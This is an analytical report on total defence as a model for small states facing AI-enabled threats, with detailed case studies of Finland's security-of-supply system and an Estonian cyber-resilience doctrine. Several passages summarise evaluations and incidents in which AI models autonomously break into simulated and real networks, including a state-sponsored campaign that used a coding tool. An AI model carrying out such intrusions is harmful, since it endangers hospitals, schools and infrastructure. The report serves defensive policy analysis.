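# Total defence as a model for small states facing AI-enabled threats

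## Total defence and the threats AI adds

Total defence is a doctrine that prepares a whole society, military and civilian, to resist attack and keep functioning in a crisis. Ministries, companies, town councils and households have their own tasks alongside the armed forces and learn them in peacetime. Small European states developed the doctrine during the Cold War. Singapore adopted it in 1984, and several countries that had let it lapse revived it after Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. Some scholars now recommend it against threats that artificial intelligence (AI) makes worse, chiefly cyberattacks and influence operations. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually concealed effort by a state or its agents to change what people in another country believe or do.

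### From the Cold War to the revival

The doctrine grew out of total war, in which whole populations became targets and the home front mattered as much as the battlefield. *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence* (Pursiainen, 2026) reviews 65 English-language articles and chapters on the subject and gives Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia as its Cold War examples. These states rejected offensive doctrines and prepared their societies to hold out against attack. Most stood outside NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but Norway was a founding member of NATO, so total defence was never only for neutral states.

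Terrain and politics shaped each country's version of total defence. Granite bedrock made it affordable for Finland to dig shelters, which can hold more than 80 percent of the population, according to *Total Defence in Comparative Perspective* (Alexander, 2025). Sweden relied more on conscription and on large reserves of fuel, food, medical supplies and industrial components, and aimed to continue resistance even in regions that an invader had cut off or occupied. Switzerland had a militia army and dispersed stockpiles against a blockade, and gave local authorities much of the responsibility. Singapore drew on the Swedish and Swiss models, though it had no hinterland to retreat into. Its framework began with five "pillars", and the government added a sixth, digital defence, in 2019.

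After 1990 the threat of invasion receded and most of these systems declined. Finland kept its own, including conscription and the shelters. Norway and Sweden gradually replaced theirs with "societal security", a broader idea that covered floods and pandemics as well as war. They began to rebuild after 2014, and with more urgency after 2022. Pursiainen, quoting an earlier study, says Switzerland has gone from "total defence paragon" to "total defence pupil". The Baltic states dropped total defence around the time they joined NATO, believing that collective defence made it unnecessary or even got in its way, and revived it in response to Russia's aggression. Alexander concludes from the Swedish case that preparedness is easier to maintain than to rebuild, because stocks, conscription capacity and institutional memory decay quickly.

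Finland calls its system "comprehensive security" and NATO uses the term "comprehensive defence". Neither concept is clearly distinct from total defence.

### What the doctrine consists of

Total defence today rests on two approaches. In a whole-of-government approach, ministries, agencies and the armed forces plan together and pool resources. In a whole-of-society approach, businesses, voluntary organisations and citizens take part as well. A government can order its own bodies to work together, at least on paper, although Norwegian exercises still showed that information flowed poorly between sectors. Whole-of-society defence depends on people and firms that the government does not command. Finland has recently moved from whole-of-government towards whole-of-society, while the Baltic states and other late adopters have mostly concentrated on coordinating their ministries.

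A whole-of-society approach becomes difficult when it involves companies. A state is legally responsible for keeping vital services going, but private firms own and run much of the critical infrastructure, meaning the systems whose failure would endanger life, the economy or the working of the state. Pursiainen notes that states often lack the authority, capacity or technical expertise to keep these services going alone, and that globalised ownership can put critical capabilities beyond a state's effective control. Voluntary groups are useful partly because they organise themselves, so a state that directs them too closely may lose that benefit.

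Civil preparedness and psychological defence are the parts of total defence that matter most for AI-enabled threats. Civil preparedness means preparing to keep essential services running in a crisis or war. In practice this has meant shelters, food and fuel reserves, first-aid training, drills, and explicit responsibilities for municipalities, hospitals and utilities. Companies also plan how to keep trading when a supplier or port fails. Psychological defence is the organised effort to keep a population informed, trusting and willing to resist when an adversary tries to mislead or demoralise it. It includes regular public messages about preparedness, reliable channels for crisis communication, media literacy, and long-term work to build trust in institutions.

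### The claim under examination

Ong Weichong, who heads the National Security Studies Programme at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, made the case for total defence in February 2025, for the country's 41st Total Defence Day. RSIS's *Singapore’s Total Defence Day Remains Relevant More Than 40 Years On* (2025) calls a whole-of-society approach "an imperative for small states" and argues that total defence "remains ever more relevant" as AI-enabled threats increase.

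Ong argues that strong armed forces still deter conventional war, but AI-enabled cyberattacks can cripple critical infrastructure, disrupt essential services and undermine public trust. Disinformation campaigns that weaken social cohesion will also become more sophisticated as the tools improve. Technical countermeasures exist, but they favour people who have access to technology, and legislation tends to arrive late. Much of the defence therefore depends on trust and cohesion, which determine how well a society recovers. Ong worries most about public attention to defence. In a January 2025 survey, 35 percent of Singaporean respondents named the cost of living and inflation as their top concern, while 8 percent named defence and national security.

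Attacks on civilians are a good reason to want a defence that includes civilians, but they don't show that such a defence works. A doctrine can become both more relevant and less effective if the threat grows where the doctrine is weak. Ong cites youth cybersecurity competitions and an infrastructure defence exercise as positive signs, but these are weak evidence for such a large claim. The commentary also predates nearly all the measurements of AI's skill at cyberattack discussed below.

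### What AI changes in cyberattack

Many break-ins exploit software flaws that the maker already knows about. When the maker publishes a fix, attackers study it to find the flaw, while users try to install it before they are attacked. AI helps attackers study fixes faster. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, found that the time from disclosure to exploitation had already shrunk to days, as Computer Weekly reported. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of vulnerability exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

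Defenders move much more slowly. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The two figures come from different firms and different data, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of the delay, but a typical organisation still seems to be weeks late.

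The Rapid7 figure covers only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited only 1 percent of the flaws AI had discovered. A researcher at VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, concluded that AI was for now helping those who look for flaws more than those who exploit them.

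The number of software flaws discovered has still risen steeply. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand in one month. This should make software safer in the long run, but in the meantime hospitals and water companies have more fixes to install, and each fix gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs.

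For most of 2026, evidence of attacks lagged behind the warnings. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). By late September suppliers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. But on November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses involved was new. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap AI models.

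*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a fast campaign against two flaws in a common piece of office software. At the end of August, four days after the flaws were disclosed, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on them. The agents broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. When the full campaign started the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and the security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The account is second-hand and appears on a venture capital firm's site, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the operator did all this with a cheap open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on sufficient hardware.

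So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) says AI is also changing the types of flaw that people find.

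### How capable the models are

States as well as criminals have used these tools. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with human operators making decisions at perhaps four to six points per intrusion. Only a few attempts succeeded. Some of the login details the model listed as obtained did not work, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These details all come from Anthropic's own account of how its product was misused.

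Better-controlled evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model averaged 16.

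That network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Progress after that was quick. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish the range. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's explanation that such skills increasingly come as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a simulated industrial control system range in 3 of 10, which no earlier model had done. AISI also tracks the length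 of task, in human working time, that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

So AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run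 took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions of the test, several of which helped the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked recent patches, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Other conditions may have made the attack harder, because the simulated company had no careless employees and none of the forgotten old equipment that real networks accumulate.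 A human guiding the model, or a larger budget, could also have improved the models' results.

A September result showed that the best-protected targets could still withstand AI models at that point. Irregular, a company that tests models on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of its easy challenges and 39 percent of its hard ones, against 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top grade, "Elite", according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But few schools, clinics or town councils are that well protected, and a doctrine that enlists the whole of society has to defend them too. The NCSC's response to the December test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes a changed "risk calculus for all organisations".

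Safeguards on commercial models slow attackers only as long as attackers need those models. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in capability, such as that of Mythos Preview. A small state would be unwise to assume that they won't.

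Defenders can use the same models, but Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that for now they cannot use them as well as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can let an AI agent loose and see what happens, but a hospital that did so on its own network might shut down a ward. If Chismon is right, this is a better argument for total defence than any in Ong's commentary, because the doctrine is mainly about settling in advance who may do what, and rehearsing it.

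None of these tests measures recovery, either. They show how cheaply a model can get into a network, but not whether a hospital that relies on that network could treat patients for a week without it. Civil preparedness has always dealt mainly with keeping services running through such disruptions.

In influence operations, AI lets a small team produce convincing text, audio and video in many languages at very little cost, so a shortage of skilled writers and translators no longer limits a campaign. Chatbots can also argue with people one at a time, and AISI has studied this form of persuasion in large experiments.

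### Four conditions

Cold War total defence depended on circumstances that its planners could mostly take for granted. This report uses the four below to test the cases. The list is the report's own and does not appear in Pursiainen, Alexander or Ong.

1. The needed resources lie within the state's reach. Sweden could fill its own fuel depots and call up its own conscripts. Frontier models come from a handful of companies, most of them American, and a small state that wants them for its defence depends on those companies and on the governments that regulate them. The foreign ownership that Pursiainen describes is an older form of the same difficulty. Open-weight models ease it somewhat, at the price of a lag of some months.

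2. There is time to mobilise. Reservists need days to reach their units, and Cold War planners hoped for at least that much warning. A week from disclosure to exploitation leaves little room for a median patching time of 87 days, and a campaign that takes 11 organisations in 26 seconds leaves no time for a meeting. Preparations made beforehand, such as backups and standing authority to disconnect a system, suffer much less from this than anything that begins with a decision.

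3. More participants mean more defence. Another trained reservist or another stocked cellar made a country a little harder to subdue, and a badly prepared household did its neighbours small harm. Computer networks can reverse this, since each connected organisation is also a possible way in to the others. Yet participants may still add strength in recovery, when a town needs people who can run things by hand.

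4. People can recognise an attack. Anyone who heard an air-raid siren or saw foreign troops knew what was happening and roughly what to do. An intruder with a valid password looks like an employee, and a fabricated video may look like the news. Ong's remedies of media literacy and confidence in mainstream media assume that citizens can learn to tell the difference, or at least know whom to ask.

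## Finland: how companies are bound into national preparedness

Finland never dismantled its Cold War system, so it has unusually long experience of preparing for war together with private companies. Finns use the term "security of supply" for keeping vital goods and services available in all circumstances. In its report on security of supply, the Finnish Government writes that preparedness depends largely on the ability of firms in critical sectors to withstand a crisis and recover quickly.

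Finland's overall plan, the government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025), lists society's vital functions and gives each ministry strategic tasks in protecting them. The government receives a report on the state of security every year. Ministries and municipalities have a legal duty to prepare. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Security of supply in Finland*, companies take part mainly by choice, because it makes business sense or their customers demand it.

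### The agency, its money and the pools

The National Emergency Supply Agency (in Finnish, Huoltovarmuuskeskus) coordinates this work. According to the agency's slides (2025), it has only 103 employees and a network of 1,500 companies and other organisations. Until this year, its board included both business executives and civil servants. On April 1, 2026, a new law made it an ordinary government agency under a director general, with a steering group drawn from the ministries in place of the board.

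A levy on fuel and electricity pays for the agency's work. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, which covers stockpiles, technical backups and planning. The levy brought in €36.4 million in 2025, while stockpiling alone cost €40.0 million, or €4.53 per resident without capital costs, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. The agency has assets of €1.97 billion, but its income had been shrinking for years. It ran persistent deficits and went without measures it considered important until the new law raised the levy in 2026.

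The best-known stocks are of fuel, grain and medicines. The National Emergency Supply Agency also plans and finances backup arrangements for information systems, data communications, financial services and the mass media, which matter more than these stocks in a cyberattack.

Competing companies prepare for crises together in "pools", which are standing groups for a single industry, such as electricity, ports, insurance or food retail. *Eighty years of comprehensive resilience and security of supply*, by the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK), counts about thirty pools and 1,500 companies that the authorities have designated as critical.

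An industry association normally hosts the pool under an agreement with the agency. The Chemical Industry Federation, for example, hosts the pools for liquid fuel and gas. Members pay nothing for membership or courses but cover their own travel, according to the federation's *Security of supply*. The construction pool tracks the industry's resources, proposes ways to secure raw materials and helps designate critical companies, according to Rakennusteollisuus RT, the builders' association. Rivals that compare their stocks and weaknesses could easily break competition law, a risk the agency examined when it reviewed the network's structure in 2025.

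That review also led Finland to change how it organises digital companies. A single Digital Pool used to bring together the critical technology and telecoms firms. In November 2025 the board of the National Emergency Supply Agency decided to replace it with four new pools and to group them with the existing Media Pool in a Digital Society Sector. The agency's *Security of supply of digital society strengthened* (2025) says that the change will let more companies take part, still voluntarily.

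### Duties, contracts and rehearsals

Finnish law requires some companies to prepare for crises. Importers of fuel and medicines must hold compulsory stocks. Telecoms operators must plan to keep their networks running during disruptions and emergencies. The Cybersecurity Act of 2025, which puts the EU's NIS2 directive into Finnish law, requires firms in critical sectors to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents.

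Contracts extend preparedness to firms that no such law covers. A hospital that buys network services can require its supplier to have backup power, restore the hospital's connection within a set time and join its exercises. The supplier may then put similar terms to its own subcontractors. The state doesn't have to inspect each of these firms, but the arrangement depends on customers being willing to pay for the extra terms and check that suppliers meet them.

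Finland also trains the people who would make decisions in a crisis. Since 1961, the armed forces have run national defence courses in which leaders from politics, the civil service, business and the media spend several weeks studying the country's defence together. Executives who attend learn which officials to call in an emergency.

TIETO, Finland's main exercise for the information society, dates from the late 1970s and takes place every other year. The 2024 round had 850 participants from over 170 organisations, according to *TIETO26 Exercise*, a guide by the technology industry's association, Teknologiateollisuus. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations signed up for the 2026 round. Participants attended training days in spring, and a three-day role-play followed in October.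 In the role-play, company crisis teams respond to simulated cyber, information and physical disruptions and have to work out what is happening from what they tell one another.

In April 2026 nearly a hundred officials and logistics managers rehearsed a scenario in which an enemy uses military force against Finland (National Emergency Supply Agency, 2026). In September more than 10,000 people from almost 500 organisations practised evacuating the population, according to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Suomessa harjoitellaan parhaillaan väestönsiirtoja valtakunnallisessa valmiusharjoituksessa* (2026).

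### One attack, followed through the system

If an attacker uses a flaw in network equipment to shut down a mobile operator, the operator should already have a continuity plan, a trained crisis team, a way to reach customers without its own network, and contracts that set out what its suppliers must do. It may also have had a warning, because the National Cyber Security Centre Finland (Kyberturvallisuuskeskus) publishes alerts about flaws that attackers are exploiting in the country. In October 2026 the centre issued an alert, *Citrix NetScaler ADC- ja Gateway-tuotteissa kriittisiä haavoittuvuuksia, useita tietomurtoja Suomessa*, telling organisations to update two widely used Citrix products without delay and check whether intruders had already got in.

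Once the network fails, the operator's own managers decide what to disconnect and what to restore first. They must tell their customers and Traficom, the transport and communications agency to which the Centre belongs, without delay. Kyberturvallisuuskeskus' *Kybersää Huhtikuu 2026* (2026), the Centre's April bulletin, explains that this duty covers any significant security breach or other event that stops or seriously disrupts a service, and the threat of one. A payment company would report to the Financial Supervisory Authority under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. Firms under the Cybersecurity Act must give a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72 hours.

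The Centre then has to find out whether other firms have the same problem. It can send them technical details of the attack through FINMISP, a national service for sharing threat data it opened in spring 2026. The police investigate the crime. The National Emergency Supply Agency asks the pools about effects elsewhere, such as whether shops can still take card payments, and can bring in the backups it has financed. The ministry responsible for the sector leads on the government's side.

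Up to this point the state has mostly informed and helped, but to give broader orders it needs the Emergency Powers Act. The Act's list of emergency conditions, in the translation on Legislationline, covers the availability of essential payment services and the functioning of information and communication systems. One operator's outage would probably not be serious enough to qualify. The government and the President must first agree that emergency conditions exist. The government then issues a decree activating particular powers, and Parliament decides whether the decree stands. After that, ministries can give companies binding orders, for example about which connections to keep open. The organisers of TIETO26 said beforehand that the game might include invoking the Act, according to Teknologiateollisuus' *TIETO26 exercise puts the focus on crisis preparedness in food sector*.

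This division of labour suits fast attacks better than central command would, because the people who can shut down a system already have the authority to do so. The Emergency Powers Act is too slow to stop an intrusion, but it could help during a long outage, when someone has to decide which customers go without service.

### AI-enabled attacks in 2025 and 2026

So far, the Finnish authorities have seen the effects of AI mainly in the number of new software flaws and in fraud. By July 2026 the international register of flaws had passed 40,000 entries for the year, compared with just over 45,000 in all of 2025. Kyberturvallisuuskeskus' *Kybersää Heinäkuu 2026* (2026) names the use of AI to search for flaws as a main cause of the increase. In April the Centre knew of only isolated frauds using AI-generated voices or pictures. By July criminals were using AI tools to make fake police videos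 aimed at residents of foreign background.

Reported incidents have not risen in the same way. The Centre received 20,890 reports in 2025, about as many as the year before, according to Kyberturvallisuuskeskus' *Tammikuun Kybersää* (2026). Over the twelve months to July 2026 it handled about 1,458 cases a month. In June Traficom's *Cybersecurity in the first half of 2026* (2026) called the situation stable, but warned that attackers now often exploit flaws very soon after they are disclosed, and sometimes before.

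These counts are weak evidence that AI-enabled attacks are rare, because many victims cannot recognise them. Traficom surveyed organisations critical to security of supply in spring 2026 and treats the results as indicative only. Of the respondents, 28 percent had noticed attacks carried out with AI, and another 28 percent could not tell whether they had suffered any. Critical firms are also adding AI to their own networks faster than they are learning to protect it. Traficom's *Tekoälyn käyttö kriittisillä sektoreilla* (2026) found that 90 percent of respondents used AI, but only 41 percent had worked out how an attacker might abuse their systems, and only 28 percent thought their skills in AI security were sufficient.

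The authorities have responded with tools and advice. In 2026, Traficom and the National Emergency Supply Agency published *Tekoälyagenttien kyberturvallisuus*, a guide to building AI agents safely. The supply agency also paid for Havaro 3, the latest version of a national system for detecting serious breaches, which Traficom completed in 2025. The new version can monitor cloud services, where companies increasingly keep their data.

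Companies do not seem to be keeping up. In 2025 the agency interviewed a record 140 critical firms and found their cyber defences no better than in 2022. Juha Ilkka, who runs its digital security programme, called the result regrettable because cybercrime had grown since then. These firms belong to the network and have access to its training and exercises, so the finding counts against the idea that membership alone improves a company's technical defences. It doesn't show how well the firms would recover, which is what the exercises mostly train.

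The TIETO26 exercise focused on food supply. Such an exercise also helps companies prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because a supermarket chain whose systems fail faces much the same problems whatever the cause. But role-play among managers cannot prepare a network for an intrusion that takes seconds. Speakers at Cyber Security Nordic, a conference in Helsinki in late October, argued that Finland must automate the defence of critical infrastructure to match the speed of attacks (Lounasheimo, 2026, *Tekoäly kiihdyttää kyberhyökkäyksiä, puolustuksen on pysyttävä mukana*). A week earlier, the Finnish government's website had gone partly out of service after a researcher using AI found a critical flaw in a programming language (Addison, 2026, *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw*).

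### Foreign cloud and AI providers

The Finnish system works best on things inside the country. The state can fill a depot with fuel and order a Finnish operator to keep a line open. It has much less control over cloud services, in which customers rent computing power and software from a provider's data centres. The National Emergency Supply Agency said in a June 2024 notice that critical organisations commonly used the cloud and increasingly depended on it. The three most common services are those of the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Kyberturvallisuuskeskus' *Joulukuun Kybersää* (2026).

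Akseli Koskela, who is in charge of preparedness at the technology industry's association, says that Finland's data, cloud services, AI models and much of its cyber defence come from international companies. Lounasheimo (2026), in *Tekoäly ja datakeskukset korostuvat varautumisessa*, also quotes him as saying that data centres and AI capability are now as critical as the power grid or the ports. Finland can guard a data centre on its soil as it would a port, but the owner can still switch off the software from abroad.

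Pools and contracts have some effect on foreign providers. Mervi Airaksinen, the managing director of Microsoft's Finnish subsidiary, was a member of the agency's last board, which gave the agency expertise and direct contact with the company. But the head of a subsidiary cannot promise what the parent company will do in a war, let alone what the American government will allow. Customers can also write guarantees into their cloud contracts, but if the provider breaks them, the customer gets compensation later and still has no service.

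Finnish and EU law make it easier to exclude a supplier than to prevent one from leaving. Finland can ban equipment that threatens national security from the critical parts of its communications networks. The agency assesses how purchases of companies and property by non-EU buyers would affect security of supply. The NIS2 directive requires large cloud providers to manage risks and report incidents, but the EU country where a provider has its main establishment supervises it, and few have theirs in Finland. None of these laws could have kept the two AI models available when Washington cut off foreign access to them in June 2026.

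The Finnish authorities aim to reduce the dependence and spread it among more partners. Riku Huttunen, who chaired the agency's board until the reform, says reducing excessive dependencies is an important part of its work. On April 27, 2026, a group of ministers agreed on measures to strengthen digital sovereignty before the government's term ends. Much of the practical effort is European. The European Commission has chosen four European companies to supply EU institutions with about €180 million of cloud services, so that no single provider becomes indispensable. In July it presented an action plan to build up the EU's own AI capabilities and encourage organisations to use AI, including open-source models, to find and fix flaws.

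These measures may eventually give Finland a choice of cloud providers, but they don't yet give it a frontier model. The closest equivalent to stockpiled grain is an open-weight model, which the state could store and run on computers in Finland without anyone's permission. But grain keeps for years, whereas an open-weight model already lags behind closed ones when it is released, and a stored copy falls further behind every month. Finland would also have to reserve the computers and train people to use the model under pressure. The agency could do this with its existing methods, although its four programmes, covering energy, transport, food and digital security, spent only €11.5 million in total in 2025.

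### Trust and the small circle

Voluntary cooperation means that a company tells its competitors and the state where it is weak. Finnish firms do this partly because they trust the officials and one another. The National Emergency Supply Agency (2024) reported that after TIETO24 a Swedish observer named Grankvist remarked on the high trust between authorities and citizens in the Nordic countries, and added that "Information exchange requires trust". A government elsewhere could copy the pools in a year and still find that participants share nothing useful in them. Alexander similarly concludes from four countries that no single model of total defence will work everywhere.

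Finland's partnership between companies and the authorities dates from the Second World War and the years just after it, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Public–private partnership*, so decades of working together may have produced some of the trust it now depends on. Companies that take part get free training, useful contacts and information from the authorities, and in the agency's surveys they ask for more exercises. Topi Manner, who runs the telecoms company Elisa and chairs the National Emergency Supply Council, wants to be sure that the agency's new legal status does not damage the voluntary work.

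Deciding how many companies to include is harder for cyber defence than for fuel. Finland can plan its fuel supply with a few importers, but an attacker looking for a way into a large company may choose a small supplier that belongs to no pool. Speakers at the Helsinki conference also raised this danger. In November 2026 the capital region's chamber of commerce surveyed its members and found small firms poorly prepared for exceptional situations. Helsingin seudun kauppakamari's *Kysely jäsenyrityksiltä* (2026) warns that this could undermine the preparedness of large companies too. The Cybersecurity Act places legal duties on some smaller firms, and Traficom has granted €1.65 million to help them comply, divided among 35 applicants at an average of about €47,000 each.

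## Estonia: a cyber defence doctrine written for AI-driven attacks

Pursiainen classes Estonia as a latecomer to total defence, but the country faced large-scale cyberattacks earlier than almost any other state. It has 1.3 million people and a 294-kilometre border with Russia, and it runs most of its public services online. In June 2026, a group of Estonian officials, bankers, academics and technology executives published a doctrine for defending such a country against AI-driven attacks. They want more compulsion than Finland uses, and they call for a "total cyber defence" that includes volunteers and ordinary citizens, although an attack may now be over before these people can respond.

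### The 2007 attacks and what Estonia built afterwards

In April 2007 the Estonian authorities removed a Soviet-era monument from central Tallinn. One person died in the riots that followed. Three weeks of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, then hit banks, news media, government sites and politicians. Carmichael (2025), in *Lessons from small and highly-digitalised Estonia*, interviewed ten officials about this and later crises. The attacks peaked on May 9, Victory Day. The Estonian authorities held Russia responsible, and Russia refused to cooperate with the investigation. Estonia's national response team had begun work only in January 2006, according to *CERT-EE* by the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency that looks after the state's shared computer systems and civilian cybersecurity.

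Governments at the time rarely admitted that they had suffered such attacks, and some Estonian officials feared that doing so would embarrass the country. The government went public anyway, and its officials have treated that openness as a precedent since. In 2008 it published one of the world's first national cybersecurity strategies, which put a civilian ministry in charge and gave RIA the job of auditing other agencies. Two universities started master's programmes in cybersecurity. NATO accredited a cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, which Estonia had been promoting for three years before the attacks gave the idea momentum.

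Estonia's voluntary Defence League has about 18,000 members, according to its *General info*. Its Cyber Defence Unit dates from 2011 and brings together IT specialists who volunteer their skills in their own time, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*. The unit works nationwide under the League's commander, and members who live abroad take part online, according to the Estonian Defence League. Conscripts can also train for cyber roles through an 11-week course and an 18-week internship. RIA keeps a "cyber reserve" of its own experts, specialists from other state agencies and members of the Cyber Defence Unit. The reserve is for incidents that severely disrupt a critical service and that the affected organisation cannot handle alone.

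Estonia also keeps a copy of its state records, including the population and land registers, in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. So far the embassy has served as a backup. The government now wants to be able to run essential services from abroad if an enemy destroys its data centres or occupies the country, according to *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia* (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026). Estonia is building the software for this on a state platform and on the American cloud services Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services.

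The plan lets the Estonian state keep working without its territory, which stockpiles and shelters could not do. It also makes the state depend on two foreign companies, whose outages could disrupt it even without an invasion. A Microsoft outage on November 12, 2026, disrupted companies and governments around the world. A copy in Luxembourg is also of limited use if an intruder has secretly altered the records before they are copied.

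### Who wrote the doctrine

According to *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), an attempted break-in that once took months of expert work now takes hours of computing, so an attacker can try many targets and fail at most of them. A defender has to cover every way in and can make few mistakes, because a false alarm may cut off a hospital or freeze payments. The time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation has also fallen to days or hours. The paper therefore argues that a small state cannot win by matching its attackers' effort and should aim to make attacks "non-decisive", so that an incident doesn't grow into a crisis and the attacker gets little for the money.

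They also think the main target is public trust. In their account, hostile states attack a democracy's networks to make the country look broken to its own citizens, and rarely to destroy the networks themselves. These states keep each incident deniable enough that allies hesitate to respond together.

Four of the ten authors held state posts, including Tõnu Grünberg, who was the deputy secretary general for digital infrastructure at the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, and Joonas Heiter, who heads RIA. The others include risk and technology managers from two banks and Rain Ottis, a professor of cyber operations at Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech). Two work for Nortal, a technology company whose customers include governments. One of them, the lead author Andres Raieste, runs its public-sector business. Nortal publishes the work as a company white paper, with its logo next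 to the ministry's.

This is a reason to treat some of the recommendations with care, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. For example, a programme to modernise old government systems with AI would create a lot of work for firms like Nortal.

The doctrine is not government policy, and the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs presents it as "a contribution" to debate. The official strategy for 2024 to 2030 is still *Cyber-conscious Estonia* (2024). The government is moving in a similar direction in some areas. For example, RIA's *The ministry’s perspective* describes a national cyber operations centre under development. Grünberg has since left the ministry to run Levira, an Estonian infrastructure company.

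### The six policies

Raieste and colleagues begin by asking parliament to define a "minimum viable state", a short, capped list of functions that the country cannot lose even for an hour. A function qualifies only if its loss would quickly threaten life, public order, financial settlement or something equally basic, and if it cannot acceptably run at reduced capacity. Their examples include the population register, control of the power grid, emergency phone lines and central bank settlement. Taxes, customs and much of healthcare go into a second tier that can run in reduced form for hours or days. The rest of the economy forms a third tier. They argue that a state cannot defend anything well if it tries to defend everything to the same standard. Finland also lists its vital functions, but Raieste and colleagues want a list that excludes most functions.

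The government would then decide who supplies each top-tier function. It could run the function itself, regulate a domestic firm, share the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially under a contract that lets it inspect the service and leave. It would keep a register of what each function depends on, and operators would rehearse their fallbacks on a published schedule. These measures would partly protect the state against foreign suppliers, who can withdraw a service or raise its price when the state needs it most.

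The authors worry less about frontier AI, and write that "the strategic asset is not the model itself" but the systems around it. That seems right as long as a state can swap one model for another, but much less so if the best models all come from companies under one foreign government.

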